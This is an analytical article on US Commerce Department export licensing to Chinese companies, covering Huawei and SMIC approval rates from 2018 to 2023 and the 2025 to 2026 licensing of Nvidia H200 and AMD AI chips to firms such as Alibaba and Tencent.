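Many of the large applications came from Huawei's suppliers. By January 2021, the Trump administration had decided to deny 116 Huawei applications, and roughly 300 more were pending. Together, these averaged about $1 billion each. If BIS completed them all in 2021 at those values, they made up about a quarter of that year's applications involving listed companies and three-quarters of the value. Excluding only the 116 denials, worth $119 billion, would raise the six-year approval rate from 38% to 44% by value and from 67% to 69% by number.

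The values grew so large because of the version of the foreign direct product rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied to Huawei in August 2020. The rule extended license requirements to foreign-made mass-market goods, which were counted at their full expected value over the life of the license. It sometimes also required licenses from companies further up the supply chain. BIS does not say how often it did, but one planned line of Huawei products could presumably generate several applications, each with its own value. The $880 billion therefore probably counts some business more than once, in addition to sales that never took place.

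| | 2021 | Other five years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,751 | 2,183 | 3,934 |
| Value approved | $222 billion | $113 billion | $335 billion |
| Value denied, revoked or returned | $337 billion | $208 billion | $545 billion |
| Approval rate by value | 40% | 35% | 38% |

Applications from 2021 make up 45% of the six-year total and about two-thirds of the approved value. That was the first full year in which both the Huawei rule and SMIC's listing were in force, and BIS was working through the Huawei backlog. In 2018, by contrast, BIS handled five applications involving listed Chinese companies. The six-year averages therefore largely reflect 2021. But 2021 doesn't explain the gap between the two approval rates, because the rate by value was even lower in the other years combined.

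BIS presented the figures as a sign of growing scrutiny. The number of listed Chinese parties rose from 218 to 787 over the period, and by 2023 they were involved in 16% of China applications, up from less than 1% in 2018. These increases show that BIS required licenses for more trade. But the approval rate for listed parties was 67%, against roughly 74% for China as a whole in a similar period, which suggests that listing made a fairly small difference to an exporter's chances. The comparison is imperfect because applications for listed companies more often concern ordinary goods, which BIS would be expected to approve.

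### Entity List or country-wide rules?

In its summary, BIS also defended its broader strategy, arguing that country-wide controls guard the most sensitive technology, while the Entity List is a "backstop" that covers less sensitive goods for particular buyers. BIS called clear technical limits for the whole country more durable and effective than relying only on company listings and case-by-case review. McCaul thought the case-by-case policies gave listed companies access to "large swaths of technology".

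Some of McCaul's evidence supports BIS. His review described how SenseTime, a Chinese surveillance company, told investors that being listed by BIS had caused it no material harm, and how US suppliers planned to keep selling to the subsidiaries of Inspur, a listed server maker. A country-wide rule closes that gap by requiring a license for sales to a subsidiary in China, whether or not BIS has listed it. McCaul's alternative, extending each listing to subsidiaries, would help but would not cover buyers with no ownership tie to a listed company.

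However, the country-wide rules on advanced chips date from October 2022, near the end of the six years. Until then, as the review noted, BIS had no country-wide control on the graphics processors used for AI. BIS therefore cannot use the rules to justify the $222 billion in approvals from 2021. It defended those approvals by saying it had followed policies set in 2019 and 2020. Under the Huawei policy, only items capable of supporting 5G faced a presumption of denial. This explains the approvals, but the Biden administration mostly kept the policy when it could have replaced it.

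BIS did change its SMIC policy and now reviews applications involving the company under the country-wide limits on advanced chips, which include logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers and below. According to Kendler, these rules require a license for any item going to a Chinese factory that develops or produces such chips. Suppliers to these factories can no longer avoid the strict policy by pointing out that their machines also make older chips. This requirement does not cover factories that make only older chips.

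The available evidence about the licensed goods supports the critics on Huawei. BIS's examples, furniture and touch sensors, were harmless, but BIS chose them, and such goods are unlikely to account for tens of billions of dollars in approvals. *Biden revoked 8 licenses for China’s Huawei in 2024, document shows* (Alper, 2024) reported that the license holders included the US chipmakers Intel and Qualcomm. Qualcomm's chief executive said in 2023 that US restrictions had not affected the company. No published record shows BIS licensing the most advanced AI chips to Huawei in these years, so the critics' evidence concerns less advanced but commercially valuable technology.

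In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60, a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. According to McCaul's review, the processor used 7-nanometer technology, advanced enough to fall under both the original SMIC threshold and the country-wide limit. Kendler nonetheless told Congress in December that the controls were working, citing in part SMIC's removal of 14-nanometer production from the services listed on its website. But SMIC could have kept using the process after it stopped advertising it, and by then it was making more advanced chips.

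McCaul wrote that SMIC had "almost certainly" needed US technology and that BIS should have treated the chip as a violation. BIS was investigating the processor but had not said whether SMIC broke any rules. SMIC might have used machines that BIS licensed under the old policy, machines it bought before its listing, or equipment it obtained illegally. Licensing policy would be at fault in the first case and enforcement in the last. The approval data do not identify the machines, so they cannot show which explanation is correct. The chip shows that the two kinds of control together had not prevented advanced production by 2023. It is weaker evidence about the country-wide rules alone, because they could not remove equipment already in SMIC's factories.

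In 2024 BIS revoked eight Huawei licenses, including some held by Intel and Qualcomm. The revocations would lower the six-year approval rate by only about 0.2 points, but they bear on both sides' arguments. BIS no longer accepted some of the trade it had approved, which is hard to reconcile with its emphasis on furniture and touch sensors. Huawei had recovered by then, with smartphone sales up 64% in the first six weeks of 2024, according to the research firm Counterpoint. But the revocations also support BIS's argument that requiring licenses let it cut off sales quickly. It could require them because Huawei was on the Entity List. Chips below the country-wide limits generally need no license when the buyer is an unlisted Chinese company, so the Entity List "backstop" was the main control on ordinary phone and laptop chips.

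## Fewer Entity List licenses and new AI chip approvals, 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration says it has nearly stopped licensing exports to companies on the Entity List. According to the *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency granted over 2,100 Entity List licenses under President Biden, most of them for SMIC and Huawei. From the second to the fourth quarter of 2025, BIS granted 16 new licenses, only for unusual cases such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries.

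These are evidently calendar quarters, since BIS places that autumn's government shutdown in the fourth. The 16 licenses therefore cover nine months, a pace of about 21 a year, compared with an average of about 525 a year under Biden. Applications for Chinese companies on the Entity List peaked in 2021, so the drop from 2024 may have been smaller than the drop from the Biden average.

The approval rate can't be calculated from this because BIS did not say how many applications it received. Sixteen approvals would be 80% of 20 applications but 4% of 400. BIS also accused the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" applications, which is hard to reconcile with BIS's own totals for 2018 to 2023, when a third of applications involving listed Chinese companies failed. Trade can also continue under older licenses even as new ones fall. A typical four-year license issued in January 2025 could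 run until January 2029 unless BIS revokes it.

### Applications that stay pending

BIS could have approved only 16 applications because it denied, returned or had not decided the others, or because exporters stopped filing. Pending applications are the hardest to detect. Suppose exporters file 200 applications, and BIS approves 16, denies four and leaves 180 pending. The approval rate is 80%, whether or not it counts returned applications, although BIS has approved only 8% of the applications filed.

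Processing times don't solve the problem. BIS processed about 30,500 applications worldwide in 2025, in an average of 62 days, up from 60 in 2024. That average covers only completed applications, so one that has been waiting for a year does not affect it until BIS decides. Even completing another 1,000 applications that had each waited 300 days would have raised the average only to about 70. This may partly explain why the technology exporters in the CSIS survey reported much longer reviews. They are also a narrower group than all applicants, and their applications probably take longer to review.

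The Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act (H.R. 1316), which became law in August 2025, requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress every year on certain license applications. It covers applications to export to companies in China and other countries under US arms embargoes if the companies are on the Entity List or a separate BIS list of military end users. For each application, the department must give the exporter, item, buyer, value, filing date and decision. Filing dates would let Congress see how long exporters wait. But most of the big Chinese technology companies that wanted US AI chips in 2026 were on neither list, so the law doesn't require reports on applications to export to them.

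### The January 2026 rule

Policy on those chips loosened. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had restricted exports of the H20, which the US company Nvidia had been selling to China without a license. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is more powerful than the H20 but not Nvidia's best chip. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect on January 13. Applications to sell the H200, the comparable MI325X from Nvidia's competitor AMD, and similar chips had faced an effective presumption of denial. BIS would now review them case by case if the exporter met certain conditions.

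EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) summarizes the main ones:

- Sales to China must not reduce the chip capacity available to US customers.
- The Chinese buyer must have compliance and screening procedures.
- The chips must undergo independent testing in the United States.

To support the first condition, the exporter must tell BIS how many units it has shipped for use in the United States, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Chips made abroad must enter the United States and incur a 25% duty before they can go on to China. This is apparently how the government collects the 25% of sales that Trump had demanded in return for allowing them. The law firm adds that a presumption of denial remains for some sales to companies headquartered in Macau or in arms-embargoed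 countries. Since China is one of those countries, this presumably applies to Chinese companies' sites outside China.

### The records of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, McCaul's successor as chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published BIS records on applications to sell these chips to Chinese companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had recently resigned, and US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips, had diverted some to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) called the release the most detailed in the history of the Export Control Reform Act. That seems right, since the records name buyers and quantities, and earlier releases mostly gave totals.

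The BIS tables were also six months old. They were dated May 11, and agency head Jeffrey Kessler testified in July that Congress already had a confidential list of the applications, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports that exporters had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips and BIS had approved 879,868, or 25.5%. This rate is a share of chips, whereas earlier rates were shares of applications or dollars, so it can't be compared with the 67% approval rate for listed Chinese companies from 2018 to 2023.

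Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, took the figures as a sign of restraint. He told CNBC that BIS had approved "about one out of every four" and was not approving everything "willy nilly", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). His ratio is correct for chips, but the approval rate for applications could be very different, because BIS can approve an application for fewer chips than the exporter requested.

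The approvals covered 21 applications. Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the 3.4 million chips as the total that Nvidia and AMD requested in those applications. If so, BIS approved at least part of all 21, an approval rate of 100%. But BIS said it had given Congress information on "both approvals and rejections", which suggests that exporters filed more than 21 applications. Neither Mast's announcement nor BIS's statement gives the number denied or returned, so the approval rate by application remains unknown.

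BIS probably made these decisions within a few months. The committee gave the period as December 2025 through May 2026, according to a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). But nearly three months after Trump's announcement, David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, told the committee that Commerce had not approved any H200 sales to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*. So the H200 approvals must date from about March to May 11.

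### The 75,000-chip limit

The largest approvals are all for the same quantity.

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Named as a Chinese Military Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | No |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | | Yes |
| DiDi | | 75,000 | No |
| Kuaishou | | 75,000 | No |
| Baidu | 43,000 | | Yes |
| BYD | 4,000 | | Yes |

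Seven approvals of 75,000 chips each make up 60% of all the chips BIS approved. The table covers 572,000 chips, and the remaining 307,868 were for other buyers.

Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in May that license terms limited each approved company to 75,000 chips. The records show that the limit did not apply to a whole corporate group, since Tencent and ByteDance each received approval for 150,000 chips. Half were from Nvidia and half from AMD, with a subsidiary as the buyer of the AMD chips. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* describes the limit as 75,000 per license, which fits the records better.

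With a limit like this, the 25.5% rate depends heavily on how many chips exporters request. They asked to sell 948,950 chips to Alibaba and its affiliates, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı*, and BIS approved 75,000, or 8%. If they had asked for only 75,000, BIS could have approved exactly the same sales and the overall rate would have been 34%. (The accounts conflict on Tencent. Anadolu gives 150,000 chips requested, the same as the number approved, while J News Network describes a single Nvidia application in December 2025 for 445,000.)

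The limit is also relevant to how carefully BIS reviewed the buyers. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, said BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny". BIS replied that several agencies take part in these decisions and that the January rule imposes significant national security requirements. Nvidia pointed to a review that lasted more than half a year and to "strict conditions and limited volumes".

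The records support Nvidia on volume. But the identical quantities approved for a ride-hailing company (DiDi), a video app (Kuaishou) and Alibaba look more like a standard quota than a judgment about each buyer's needs or risks. BIS may still have examined every buyer closely before applying the quota. The list of approved quantities doesn't show whether it did, and the conditions in the rule don't show how BIS checked that applicants met them.

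### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

The committee stressed that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's Chinese Military Companies list. BIS approved 272,000 chips for the four, or 31% of the total approved. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies received over 30% of the AI chips sent to China, and questioned whether Commerce had conducted any serious security review. His percentage is correct for approvals, but the records do not show how many chips were shipped.

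Some of the buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licenses, Inquisitr reports, citing Bloomberg Law, so "over 30%" may overstate what BIS approved for companies listed at the time. McGuire's criticism still partly holds, because Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. Even if the other three buyers all joined later, 150,000 chips, or 17% of the total, were for a company already listed.

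The Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List and does not itself require a license or a refusal. BIS could therefore approve these sales without breaking its rules, and they would not have counted toward its Entity List total even if it had approved them in 2025. The drop to 16 licenses is only a partial measure of US policy, because BIS can be very strict with companies on the Entity List while licensing more powerful technology to large companies that are not on it. Meeks also said in July 2026 that Commerce had added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since October, the longest gap in more than a decade.

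### Intermediaries

Mast was mainly concerned about the companies that would handle the chips. All but two of Nvidia's applications listed both Maginfra and New Matrix among the firms that might install the systems in data centers, according to Anadolu Agency. Mast called the two "fake companies" and suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times had reported that they had empty offices and connections to companies under national security sanctions. The exporters rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application.

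Mast said "if BIS approved" sales to these firms, and naming a company in an application doesn't prove that the license allowed it to take part. But BIS approved Nvidia sales to at least five buyers. If each buyer had its own application, at least three of the approved applications must have named Maginfra and New Matrix. BIS could have excluded the two firms through license conditions, so the terms of those licenses matter more here than the approval rate. Lenovo, an intermediary, confirmed in May that it was one of several companies approved to sell the H200 in China under Nvidia's license.

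The "low" ratings are weak evidence because the exporters wrote them and wanted the sales. Huang's testimony in December gave further reason to doubt them. According to Meeks's account in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), Huang had previously denied that Nvidia chips were being diverted to China, but accepted under questioning that some had been. That admission does not show that anyone diverted chips sold under the H200 licenses.

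### From approval to delivery

BIS marked the approved sales "Approved, not shipped" in its May 11 tables. A few days later, Reuters reported that the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200 chips but that Nvidia had not delivered any.

Beijing largely caused the delay. Early in 2026 the Chinese government gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent conditional permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*. BIS had licensed 225,000 for the three companies by May. But one source said that the Chinese terms were too restrictive and that customers were not yet placing orders. In April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate hearing that China's government had not let the companies buy the chips because it wanted them to invest in domestic ones.

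Kessler testified in July that shipments had begun but were "very few". Shipments then increased. Nvidia reported on November 17 that sales of H200 and related chips in China had brought in $2.4 billion in its latest quarter. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or about a tenth of the number BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD together. The number could be lower if the "related" products include other equipment. Nvidia said the same week that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, despite its remaining approvals.

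Critics who treated the 879,868 approvals as deliveries greatly overstated how many chips China had received, at least through sales under these licenses. Rasgon called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" next to the size of the market. That describes their importance to Nvidia's business, but tens of thousands of H200s could still matter to a Chinese AI company that had few comparable chips.

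Deliveries also don't include chips that Chinese companies used without importing them. Until November 16, 2026, a Chinese company could rent Nvidia computing power from a data center in a third country. BIS then issued a rule to close this loophole and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Four days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" now that remote access had been curtailed.

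Members of Congress from both parties were not satisfied. After Huang's interview on December 1, Meeks said Congress must learn why the administration "did not carefully vet and reject H200 license applications". If Meeks meant that BIS rejected nothing, this would conflict with the agency's statement about rejections, but it is fair to ask how BIS chose which applications to reject. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed. He also asked for every "is informed" letter since January 2025, in which BIS tells a company that it needs a license to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed. Lutnick is due to testify before Scott's committee, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee* (2026).
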